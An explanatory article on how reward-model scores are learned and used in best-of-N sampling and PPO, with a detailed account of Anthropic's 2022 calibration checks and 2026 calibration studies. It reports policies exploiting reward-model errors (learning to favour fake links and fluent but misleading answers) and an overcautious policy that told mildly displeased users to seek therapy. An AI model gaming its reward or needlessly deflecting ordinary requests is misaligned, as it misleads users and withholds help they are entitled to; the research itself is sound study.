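# Reward model scores in best-of-N sampling and PPO, and when those scores are calibrated

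## How reward scores are learned, and what best-of-N and PPO do with them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score, for the quality of the response. Developers use reward models where no simple program can check an answer, such as whether a summary is faithful or advice is useful. Training a language model takes far more judgements than people can supply, so people judge some answers and the reward model learns to predict their judgements. It can then score as many new answers as the developers generate. When those scores are used to train the language model that writes the answers, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

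The score is a proxy for true quality and can be wrong. True quality can mean human preference, correctness or, in some experiments, the output of a stronger "gold" reward model that replaces human judges.

Best-of-N sampling draws N responses to a prompt, scores each and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the language model. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the language model so that high-scoring responses become more probable. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is the policy, and the version from which training starts is the reference policy. Best-of-N only requires the scores to put the responses to a prompt in the right order. PPO is also affected by how far apart the scores are, and calibration concerns whether those distances are meaningful.

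### From a choice between two responses to a score

Reward scores are learned from human choices, in which a labeler reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected such choices for summaries of Reddit posts. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to rank responses to 33,000 prompts covering a much wider range of requests, and used the rankings to train the InstructGPT models.

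To turn choices into numbers, both groups relied on the Bradley–Terry model. It is much older than machine learning: Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry proposed it independently in 1952, as *Bayesian Bradley-Terry Framework for Ranking Multi-Indicator Entities* (2026) recounts. The model assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the score gap:

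$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so the gap between the two scores is the log-odds of the preference. With a gap of 0, each response is chosen half the time. The higher-scored response is chosen 73 percent of the time with a gap of 1, 88 percent with a gap of 2, and 95 percent with a gap of 3.

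The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Training shows it pairs in which a person chose $y_w$ over $y_l$, and adjusts its parameters to lower the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. If the model scores the chosen response 3 points higher, the loss on that pair is about 0.05. Equal scores cost 0.69, and a gap of 3 in the wrong direction costs 3.05. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences, which is exactly what it is.

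Minimising this loss trains the size of the gap between two scores as well as their order. Suppose many people compare the same two responses and a share $p$ of them choose A. The slope of the average loss with respect to the gap is then $\sigma(\text{gap}) - p$, which is zero only when the predicted share equals the real one. If 73 percent choose A, a gap of 0.2 is too small and a gap of 4 is too large, although both put A first. So with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training would produce gaps of the right size. But in real datasets, most pairs get only one or a few labels, and a network that memorises a pair can keep lowering its loss by widening the gap. Ouyang and colleagues saw overfitting of this general sort. Their labelers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, giving up to 36 pairs, and when they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted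 in a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step prevented this.

Labelers also disagree about which response is better, and those in Ouyang and colleagues' study agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. The study's reward models scored the preferred response higher in 72.4 percent of pairs from labelers whose choices were in the training data, and in 69.6 percent of pairs from other labelers. This percentage, called rank accuracy, is the usual headline figure for a reward model, but it doesn't measure how far apart the two scores are.

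Sometimes no set of scores can fit the choices. If 73 percent prefer A to B and 73 percent prefer B to C, then under the Bradley–Terry model 88 percent must prefer A to C, because the gaps between scores add up. If the real figure is 73 percent, no three scores reproduce all three numbers. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states the general condition that exact scores exist if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. Choices can meet this condition without reflecting good judgement. For example, a steady preference for familiar formats can meet it perfectly, and the resulting scores then measure familiarity. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, object more broadly to reading choices as reward. They argue that people judge a response, particularly a half-finished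 one, against what could have come of it, so a choice reveals regret rather than reward.

### What the choices leave open

Add a constant $c(x)$ to the score of every response to prompt $x$. The gap between any two of them becomes

$$\big(r(x,A) + c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,B) + c(x)\big) = r(x,A) - r(x,B)$$

and nothing has changed: the predicted preferences are the same, and so is the loss. The constant can be 5 for one prompt and −40 for another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by such a function of the prompt, and human choices between responses to the same prompt cannot tell equivalent functions apart.

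The data fix no zero point for the scores and give no basis for comparing them across prompts. If a poem scores 4.1 and a piece of code scores 2.3, the poem is not necessarily the better work. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses nearly the same example, saying that if a dataset compares poems only with poems and code only with code, a comparison of scores between the two is "not grounded". The network still returns a number for each, but the offset comes from its starting weights and how it happens to generalise, because no label constrains it. A rule such as "show the user any answer that scores above 2" has the same problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that a single Bradley–Terry score has no meaning as a probability, and that a system that needs a probability, for instance to decide whether an answer is safe to release, has to add a separate calibration step.

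Two early OpenAI projects chose a zero point for their reward scores. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their labelers' demonstrations. Each shift added the same constant to every score, which put the numbers in a convenient range but did not remove the offsets that vary from prompt to prompt.

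Doubling every score changes the loss, so fitting determines the scale of the scores, which depends on how consistently people choose. If everybody prefers the version of an email without the typo, the fitted gap is large, even though the typo hardly matters. The gap between two deep and very different essays can be small because readers split evenly. A gap in Bradley–Terry scores therefore measures how much people agree on a choice, and reading it as an amount of quality requires a further assumption.

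### What a graded number offers

A model can also judge responses without scores by comparing them two at a time. Comparing every pair among N responses takes N(N−1)/2 comparisons, or 2,016 for 64 responses, while a reward model needs only 64 scorings. A knockout tournament needs only 63 comparisons, but its result can depend on the order of the matches if the judge is inconsistent. Scores avoid this problem because if A outscores B and B outscores C, then A outscores C. Scoring each response once also saves computation during training. For nine ranked responses, Ouyang and colleagues ran their reward model nine times and calculated all 36 pairwise differences from the scores.

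A pass/fail label is cheaper still and often easier to get right, but it doesn't distinguish a good response from a slightly better one. If 40 of 64 responses pass, the label gives no reason to pick one of the 40 over another. This is a bigger problem in reinforcement learning, because when a policy's responses to a prompt all pass or all fail, the labels don't indicate how to improve it. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of safety classifiers in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*. The classifiers' probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, which is fine for filtering but gives a training algorithm almost no differences in reward to learn from.

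Pass/fail labels can still produce graded scores. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an outcome reward model as one that trains on solutions marked correct or incorrect and learns to predict the probability of correctness. Because each label applies to a single response rather than a pair, the labels fix a zero point, and a prediction of 0.5 is meant to have the same meaning on every prompt.

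### Best-of-N

The algorithm has three steps.

1. Draw N responses to the prompt, independently, from the reference policy.
2. Score each with the reward model.
3. Return the response with the highest score.

Only step 3 uses the scores, and only to find the largest. Cubing every score, exponentiating it, or adding 100 to it therefore doesn't change which response is selected. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest case, a score equal to true quality plus a constant. Every score is numerically wrong, but the ranking is perfect, so best-of-N selects the same response as it would using true quality.

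Although no parameter changes, the responses that come out follow a new distribution, and Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive it exactly. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a fresh response from the reference policy scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. All N draws score no higher than $y$ with probability $F(y)^N$, and all N score strictly lower with probability $F^-(y)^N$. If no two distinct responses have the same score, best-of-N therefore returns $y$ with probability

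$$\pi_N(y \mid x) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$$

The scores affect best-of-N only through $F$, that is, through their ranks. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extends this to true quality by expressing the expected quality of the returned response as an average of true quality over the score quantiles, weighted more heavily toward the top as N grows. When ties are negligible, the weight at quantile $u$ is $N u^{N-1}$. At N = 64, half of the weight lies above the 98.9th percentile, so a reward model that is accurate on ordinary responses can still work badly for best-of-64 if it is wrong about the top one percent.

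How far does best-of-N move from the reference policy? The standard measure is the KL divergence. For a new policy $\pi$ and the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ it is the average of $\log\,[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural. Papers on RLHF long quoted

$$\text{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which comes to 0.64 nats at N = 4, 1.84 at N = 16 and 3.17 at N = 64. At 3.17 nats a selected response is, on geometric average, about 24 times as probable as it was under the reference policy. Sixteen times as many samples, from 4 to 64, buy only about 2.5 nats.

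Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is in general an upper bound on the divergence. Their counterexample to equality has two possible outputs, each with probability one half. As N grows, best-of-N soon returns the better one almost every time, and the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula overestimates the divergence because it ignores repeated draws, which add nothing to the choice. If no single response has probability above $\delta$, the formula's error is at most $2N(N-1)\delta$, which is under 0.01 nats for N = 64 and a $\delta$ of one in a million. Such a condition usually holds for responses of several paragraphs but never for yes-or-no answers. Beirami and colleagues also proved that best-of-N beats a single draw from the reference policy, as judged by the reward model's own scores, at a rate of at most N/(N+1),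 which is 80 percent at N = 4 and 98.5 percent at N = 64.

Best-of-N has to generate N responses for every answer it returns, while PPO's extra computation happens once, during training.

### PPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed PPO for simulated robots and video games. Stiennon and colleagues, and then Ouyang and colleagues, applied it to language models, replacing the game score with the score from a learned reward model.

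**Sample.** The current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts.

**Score.** The reward model gives each finished response a score $r(x,y)$. There are no scores for half-finished responses.

**Subtract the KL penalty.** The quantity that PPO maximises is the score less a charge for moving away from the reference policy:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

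Subtracting the two logarithms gives the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities, and the KL coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily it counts against the score. Say $\beta$ is 0.1 and the current policy gives a response ten times the probability that the reference policy gave it. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so the penalty is 0.23, and a score of 2.0 shrinks to 1.77. In practice, the penalty is applied at each token (a word or piece of a word), and the score is added at the last one. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on. When responses are far from that training data, the policy can keep raising its score while true quality stalls or falls, which is called overoptimisation.

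**Computing the advantage.** A second network, the value function, estimates the total reward to expect from the text so far. The advantage is the actual total reward minus that estimate. If the value function predicted 1.2 for the response above, whose reward was 1.77, the advantage is 0.57 and the update will make the response more probable. If it predicted 2.5, the advantage is −0.73 and the update will make the response less probable. Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. both started the value function as a copy of the reward model.

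**Take a clipped update.** Let $\rho$ be the probability of a token under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch, and $A$ the advantage. PPO raises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

averaged over tokens, where the clip function holds $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, once a good token has become 20 percent more probable there is nothing to gain from pushing it further in this round. The minimum makes the rule one-sided. If an update has moved a token the wrong way, the clip does not apply and the full push to correct it remains. PPO takes several passes over the batch under this rule, then samples afresh. On seven simulated robotics tasks Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalised score of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit of any kind, where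 0 is the level of a random policy.

Clipping limits how far the policy moves from where it began each round, while the KL penalty limits how far it drifts from the reference policy over the whole of training.

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change PPO's update on average. The value function can learn to predict the constant and so subtract it, and Lambert shows that subtracting any quantity that depends only on the prompt and the text so far leaves the expected update unchanged. Until the value function learns the constant, it still adds noise. The size of the gaps between scores does affect the update. Doubling an advantage doubles its effect on the update until clipping stops it, which is one reason developers often rescale scores before training.

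PPO remains the most widely used optimiser in the standard RLHF pipeline, according to Kim and colleagues. Lambert describes simpler related algorithms that drop the value function and compare each response's score with the average score of other responses to the same prompt. He also notes that KL penalties have become less common where the reward depends on whether the answer is correct, as in training on mathematics, and that many such projects turn the penalty off.

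### The policy that PPO aims at

The objective can be solved on paper. For each prompt, PPO tries to maximise the expected score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute $\pi^*$ back into the objective, which then becomes $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. The first term does not depend on the policy and the second is smallest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$.

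The formula is easier to read as odds. For two responses to the same prompt,

$$\frac{\pi^*(A \mid x)}{\pi^*(B \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)} \cdot \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,A) - r(x,B)}{\beta}\right)$$

Each point of score gap multiplies the odds by $e^{1/\beta}$. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding a constant to all scores for a prompt changes neither the preferences they imply nor the ideal policy. If A and B are the only options and start out equally likely, then at $\beta = 1$ the ideal policy writes A with probability $\sigma(\text{gap})$, which is the share of people who prefer A under the Bradley–Terry model. A smaller $\beta$ gives the majority's choice a probability above its share, and a larger one moves the policy toward an even split.

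A real PPO run may not reach the policy given by the formula, because it has finite data and a finite number of updates. How quickly it moves toward that policy depends partly on reward variance, the spread of scores over the responses that the policy being trained is likely to write.

### Four responses and two reward models

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, A to D, each with probability 25 percent under the reference policy. One reward model scores them 0, 1, 2 and 3, and another scores them 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 3. Both models put the responses in the same order, so they have the same rank accuracy whatever the correct order is.

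Choosing the best of the four responses returns D under either model. If best-of-4 instead draws four responses at random, it may repeat some and miss D, but the formula for $\pi_N$ still gives the same probabilities for both models. PPO's ideal policy with $\beta = 1$ gives different probabilities for each model.

| Response | Score, first model | Score, second model | Best-of-4 with random draws, either model | Ideal policy, first model | Ideal policy, second model |
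|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.4% | 3% | 4% |
| B | 1 | 0.1 | 6% | 9% | 5% |
| C | 2 | 0.2 | 25% | 24% | 5% |
| D | 3 | 3 | 68% | 64% | 86% |

Under the first model C keeps almost all of its original share. Under the second it falls to a fifth of it, because a score of 0.2 is hardly distinguishable from A's 0 when D stands at 3. The second policy has also travelled further, 0.82 nats from the reference policy against 0.44, at the same $\beta$. (The best-of-4 policy is at 0.59 nats, a little under the 0.64 of the KL formula, since with only four responses repeats are common.)

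The ranking of the answers alone does not determine which policy is better. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first model predicts that 73 percent of people prefer D to C, and the second predicts 94 percent. If the real figure is 73 percent, the second model has trained the policy away from C even though C is a decent answer. If D's high score is a mistake, the second policy still produces D on 86 percent of its attempts.

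Doubling all of the first model's scores has the same effect as halving $\beta$, because only the ratio $r/\beta$ appears in the solution. Either change raises D's share to 86 percent and lowers C's to 12. A developer who tunes $\beta$ by experiment can therefore correct a uniform error of scale. Tuning can't correct uneven errors, since no value of $\beta$ turns 0, 0.1, 0.2, 3 into 0, 1, 2, 3. And because all prompts normally share one $\beta$, responses change more on prompts where the scores are widely spread than on prompts where they are close together.

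A score that ranks outputs in the wrong order hurts both best-of-N and the exponential formula. Wahi ran the two formulas on five outputs, with a score that overrates the two rarest, both of them poor. True quality started at 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under best-of-N, it rose to 0.68 as N grew, then fell toward 0.10. Under the exponential formula, it peaked at 0.67 as $\beta$ shrank, then fell to 0.40 by the time $\beta$ reached 0.05.

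### Four senses of calibration

Statisticians usually call a forecast calibrated if events it gives an 80 percent probability happen 80 percent of the time. Reward scores are not always probabilities, and researchers who call them calibrated can mean at least four things.

- **Pairwise calibration:** a given score gap predicts the rate at which people prefer the higher-scored response. Across all pairs with a gap of 1, people choose the higher-scored response 73 percent of the time.
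- **Quantile calibration:** the score equals the share of the reference policy's responses to that prompt which the response beats. A score of 0.9 means better than nine in ten of the answers the starting model would have given.
- **Outcome calibration:** the score equals the share of responses with that score which are correct or acceptable. Of the responses scored 0.8, about 80 percent are correct. This is the definition that Jiang and colleagues use.
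- **Tail calibration:** true quality keeps rising with the score among the very highest-scored responses. The top one in a thousand by score is better on average than the rest of the top one percent.

A reward model can have one of these properties without the others. Adding 7 to every score preserves pairwise calibration but breaks outcome calibration, and doubling every score breaks both. Tail calibration is unaffected by either change, or by any other rescaling that keeps the order, as Gui and colleagues point out, which makes it the natural sense of calibration for best-of-N. PPO depends on the gaps between scores, so pairwise calibration bears on it most directly. A fixed acceptance threshold needs outcome calibration, or something close to it. Quantile calibration makes scores comparable across prompts, but only relative to what the reference policy can do, so a response can score 0.99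 and still be wrong if the policy always fails on that prompt.

Expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score are two common measures of how far predicted probabilities are from the truth. To calculate ECE, one groups the predictions into bins (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and averages the distance between each bin's average prediction and observed frequency, weighting each bin by its size. The Brier score is the average of $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the predicted probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better for both. For pairwise calibration, $p$ is $\sigma(\text{gap})$ and the event is that a person chose the higher-scored response. For outcome calibration, $p$ is the score itself and the event is that the response is correct.

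ECE and the Brier score can rank models differently. If 90 of 100 responses on an easy topic are correct, and 30 of 100 on a hard topic, a model that scores the easy ones 0.9 and the hard ones 0.3 has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.15. A model that scores every response 0.6 also has an ECE of 0, because 120 of the 200 are correct, but its scores don't distinguish between responses, and its Brier score is 0.24. A third model scores the easy ones 0.99 and the hard ones 0.01. It orders the responses as the first model does, but has an ECE of 0.19 and a Brier score of 0.20.

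*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measured ECE for real reward models on RewardBench 2, where a reward model must pick the best of four candidate responses. It converts the four scores to probabilities with the same arithmetic as the ideal policy at $\beta = 1$, so the two reward models in the example above would give D probabilities of 64 and 86 percent. The better-calibrated models were mostly also the more accurate ones, but the correlation was imperfect and varied with the category of prompt. A high place on the leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that a model's score gaps have the right size.

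## Anthropic's 2022 preference models: do score gaps predict human choices?

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, were about to train a chat assistant with PPO, and they wanted to know whether their reward scores meant what the Bradley–Terry model says they mean. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the check. It was a test of pairwise calibration: when one response outscores another by 1 point, do people choose it 73 percent of the time? (They call their reward models "preference models".)

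### The data and the models

Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a language model, which offered two responses at every turn. For the helpfulness data, they picked the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The reward model then learned to score the less harmful one higher.

The first batch contained 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, collected before any reinforcement learning. The second contained 52,000 helpfulness comparisons and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons, and came from best-of-N sampling, usually with N = 16, using a reward model trained on the first batch. Most experiments used the two batches together.

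The labels were noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63 percent of the pairs they checked. Workers also marked how strongly they preferred a response, and Bai and colleagues discarded the pairs with the weakest preferences, so the calibration results apply to pairs on which the worker had a reasonably clear preference.

Anthropic trained reward models in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Each started as an ordinary language model and was trained first on comparisons built from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, then on the crowdworkers' choices. Anthropic made only one pass through the data at each stage to limit overfitting. This probably also kept the score gaps from growing too wide.

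### The calibration plot

For this test, the researchers trained on 65 percent of the comparisons and held out 35 percent, instead of their usual 5, to have enough pairs to measure. They calculated the difference between the two responses' scores in each held-out pair, then plotted how often the crowdworker had chosen the higher-scored response at each score gap. A black line showed the Bradley–Terry prediction.

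Reward models trained only on helpfulness data followed the line closely. Those trained on both kinds of data were slightly underconfident, meaning people chose the higher-scored response a little more often than the gap predicted. The paper shows these results as curves and gives no ECE, so they can't be compared directly with later measurements.

Bai and colleagues wanted calibrated scores so that they could interpret the reward during training. If a policy's responses score 1 point above those of the reference policy, crowdworkers should prefer them about 73 percent of the time, which is equivalent to a lead of 174 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. The researchers say this holds only if the people using the model resemble the crowdworkers and the scores stay within the range covered by the calibration test. PPO makes the second condition harder to meet because it trains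 the policy to score higher.

### Why the best responses are hard to tell apart

The researchers also looked at pairs in which both responses scored above some threshold. As they raised the threshold, rank accuracy fell.

Anthropic's researchers give three reasons why the reward model is less accurate when both responses score highly. Telling two sophisticated answers apart may take more ability than telling a good answer from a bad one. The training data contain few excellent responses, so the model has had few examples to learn from. And two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores, so the choice between them is close.

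The last reason would lower accuracy even for a perfectly calibrated reward model. Suppose typical pairs have a score gap of 2 and pairs near the top have a gap of 0.5. A calibrated model would then be right on 88 percent of the typical pairs and 62 percent of the pairs near the top, as its scores predict. So a fall in accuracy doesn't establish a fall in calibration. Testing for that would require redrawing the calibration plot using only high-scoring pairs.

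Bai and colleagues nevertheless write later in the paper that calibration gets worse at higher scores, citing the calibration plot. But that plot sorts pairs by the difference between the two responses' scores, not by how high the scores are. Their reinforcement learning runs are better evidence of problems at high scores.

### Raw scores as rewards

The researchers used the raw preference model score as the reward for PPO. They say there is "no good reason" for this choice beyond simplicity and its use in earlier projects. They suspected that penalizing bad responses more heavily might improve the worst outputs, but did not try it.

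Their remark identifies a limit of calibration. A calibrated gap gives the right log-odds of a preference, but that doesn't establish that log-odds are the right thing to maximise. Suppose a response is compared with an answer that scores 0. Raising the response's score from 0 to 1 increases its chance of being preferred from 50 to 73 percent, while raising it from 3 to 4 increases the chance from 95 to 98 percent. Both improvements add the same amount to the raw score, but a bounded reward, which levels off at high scores, would increase more for the first.

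The KL coefficient $\beta$ was only 0.001. The policy typically stayed within 100 nats of the reference policy, so the penalty typically lowered the reward by less than 0.1. A score gap of 0.1 corresponds to a predicted 52.5 percent chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response. The researchers thought the penalty might be "wholly unnecessary".

With this $\beta$, the formula for PPO's ideal policy multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response by $e^{1000}$ for each point of score gap. Even a gap of 0.01 multiplies them by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The ideal policy would return the highest-scoring response almost every time, even if that score was wrong. At that limit only the order of the scores matters, as in best-of-N with an enormous N. The real policies stayed well short of it because training moved them in small steps and then stopped. The sizes of the gaps still mattered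 during training because they determined the size of each update.

### Training against one half of the data, checking with the other

Because the penalty was so weak, little prevented the policy from exploiting mistakes in the reward model. To see when the exploitation began, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained policies with PPO against the first model and used the second only to score the resulting policies.

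Both scores should rise if the policy is really improving, but only the first should keep rising if the policy is exploiting quirks that the first reward model picked up from its half of the data. The researchers ran this experiment with policies of seven sizes, once using a 52-billion-parameter reward model for all of them and once using a reward model matched to each policy's size. They scored every policy with held-out reward models of all seven sizes.

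In every case, the two scores agreed early in training and later separated, with the held-out model giving the lower one. In the highlighted run, the scores agreed for about 150,000 training samples. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. Before the scores separated, they rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The researchers' explanation is that while the policy has changed by only a small amount $\delta$, the score changes in proportion to $\delta$ and the divergence in proportion to $\delta^2$.

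This test is much cheaper than collecting new human judgements, but the researchers acknowledge that it can miss errors both reward models share. Both halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers, who often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work. Two reward models trained on those choices could both reward fake links, and their scores would still agree as the policy learned to invent more of them. The responses in this experiment were also capped at 32 tokens, so it covers only very short answers.

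On a separate set of test pairs, the 52-billion-parameter reward model put 86 percent in the right order, but it scored the worse response much higher in three. In each of the three, the better response admitted ignorance and the worse one was polished but misleading. The worst case was a question about how US presidential elections work, where a fluent answer with errors about the Electoral College far outscored an admission of not knowing. Anthropic staff had written the fluent answer, whereas the reward model had trained only on text from language models. The model's good calibration on held-out crowdworker pairs evidently did not carry over to that answer.

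### One score for two kinds of prompt

Earlier in the project, many of the trained policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive, telling users who expressed the slightest displeasure to seek therapy.

Bai and colleagues traced this to the scores. They took a policy trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness prompts and compared its scores on each type with those of human-labelled responses to the same type. On harmlessness prompts, the policy's scores were in the upper tail, almost beyond anything in the comparison data. On helpfulness prompts, they were well within the usual range. Training had optimized the policy too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

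Averaging over all prompts would have hidden this. Scores have no common zero point across prompts, so the researchers had to compare each score with the distribution of scores for the same kind of prompt. Quantile calibration is based on a similar idea.

The imbalance came from how PPO weighs score gains across prompts, not from prompt-specific constants, which don't affect its average update. PPO treats a point gained on one kind of prompt as worth the same as a point gained on the other. Refusing a harmful request is easy to learn and earns a high harmlessness score, while being more helpful takes skill. A habit of caution can therefore raise the total reward even if it makes ordinary answers worse. The human choices don't determine how to weigh the two kinds of gain against each other, because no crowdworker compared a good refusal with a good answer to an ordinary request.

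The data collection method made this worse. Workers always continued the conversation with the more harmful response, so the later turns contained few examples of a really good reply to a harmful request, such as one that explains the problem and tries to talk the person out of it. With so few of these examples, the reward model mainly learned what to avoid. The researchers partly fixed the behaviour by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in PPO, which changes how much each kind of prompt counts in total but not the scores themselves.

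### Fresh comparisons from each new policy

The researchers believed that their reward models failed at high scores because they had seen too few high-scoring responses. Their remedy, which they call iterated online RLHF, was to let the trained policies supply them:

1. Train the best policy possible with the current reward model.
2. Have crowdworkers compare its responses.
3. Add these comparisons to the old ones and train a new reward model from scratch.
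4. Train a new policy with it, and repeat.

They did this roughly weekly for about five weeks and collected 22,000 new helpfulness comparisons. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so they deployed several versions at once to keep some diversity in the data.

The new data did fill in the top of the score range. The final reward model scored the new responses highest on average, followed by the best-of-N responses and then the original ones. Its accuracy in ranking pairs fell from 74 percent on the original data to 70 percent on the best-of-N data and 67 percent on the new data.

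Anthropic ran a controlled comparison to find out whether better data or just more data had helped. One policy used a reward model trained on 44,000 of the original comparisons. The other used a reward model trained on 44,000 comparisons split equally among the original, best-of-N and new data. All other settings were identical, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is good evidence that it helps to collect comparisons of the kind of outputs the policy now produces.

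It is weaker evidence about calibration, which the researchers had hoped to improve. Crowdworkers compared snapshots of the final policy from different points in training, and their choices showed that it had improved, but significantly less than its scores predicted. Part of the shortfall arose because the policy wrote only one reply at the end of an existing conversation during training, whereas in the human test the models being compared had written the earlier replies too. Directly scoring the responses from the human test removed a significant part of the discrepancy.

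Some of the remaining overestimate may come from the Bradley–Terry assumption that score gaps add up. Bai and colleagues expect two accurate gaps of 2 points to combine into a true gap of less than 4. A long training run covers a large total gap, so this error would make the predicted improvement too large.

They also recalculated the Elo ratings using only which response the reward model scored higher in each comparison, ignoring the size of the gap. The prediction was about as far off as before. But this method also exaggerates differences between policies, because it counts a predicted 60 percent preference as a certain win, so the result doesn't show that the gap sizes were harmless.

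### Public reward models in 2026

Bai and colleagues tested their own reward models on their own crowdworkers' choices. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (May 2026) covers the Bradley–Terry reward models on the public leaderboard of *RewardBench 2* (2025). It leaves out a category of prompts with several correct answers and two models trained by a different method, whose outputs don't convert to probabilities in the same way.

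Each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones. To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), the study pooled the probabilities for all four responses across prompts and grouped them into ten equal-width bins. The ten best-calibrated models include some built on Llama, Meta's open-weight language model, and some developed by Skywork.

Well-calibrated models were usually accurate too, but part of that link is arithmetic. Imagine a reward model with gaps so wide that it always gives one response a probability of 1 and the others 0. If it picks correctly a fraction $a$ of the time, its ECE is

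$$\tfrac{1}{4}(1-a) + \tfrac{3}{4}\cdot\tfrac{1-a}{3} = \tfrac{1-a}{2}$$

A model that is always certain has an ECE of 0.15 at 70 percent accuracy and 0.05 at 90 percent. The second model looks better calibrated only because it makes fewer mistakes. A model that scores all four responses equally has an ECE of 0. An ECE on this benchmark is therefore hard to interpret without the model's accuracy.

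The link between calibration and accuracy also varied by subject. Models' calibration rankings matched their accuracy rankings most closely for safety prompts and for spotting off-topic answers, and least closely for mathematics and for following precise instructions. *Calibrated Preference Learning* suggests that confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in mathematics and precise instructions because a small slip can make the whole answer wrong, while quality is more gradual in the other two areas, but it doesn't test this explanation.

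Two other 2026 papers report low calibration errors for new kinds of reward model. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trained models to predict a distribution over quality ratings. On the original RewardBench, the baseline had 70 percent accuracy and an ECE of 0.27, while the best new model had 91 percent accuracy and an ECE of 0.05. Accuracy rose here too, so we can't credit the whole drop in ECE to better-sized score gaps.

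*WildReward* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.028 on pairs of responses, but only after fitting a slope and an offset that convert score gaps into probabilities. The paper fits them on half of the benchmark and measures the error on the other half. The low ECE means that a simple correction can turn the gaps into well-calibrated probabilities. PPO would normally use the uncorrected scores, and at a fixed $\beta$ an error in their scale changes the policy that maximizes its objective.

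## Reward models that overpay for stated confidence and for length

Anthropic's calibration plot pooled all the held-out pairs, which can hide errors that cancel out. For example, when the score gap is 1, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people choose the higher-scored response 73 percent of the time. In a hypothetical set of 200 such pairs, the higher-scored response is longer in 100, and people choose it in 60 of those. It is shorter in the other 100, and people choose it in 86. The total is 146 out of 200, or 73 percent, so the scores are calibrated on average even though they overrate longer responses. To match people's choices, the gap should be about 0.4 in the first group and 1.8 in the second.

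The errors stop cancelling once someone optimises the score, because optimisation shifts the mix of responses toward those the reward model scores too high. Best-of-N selects more of these responses, and PPO trains the policy to write them.

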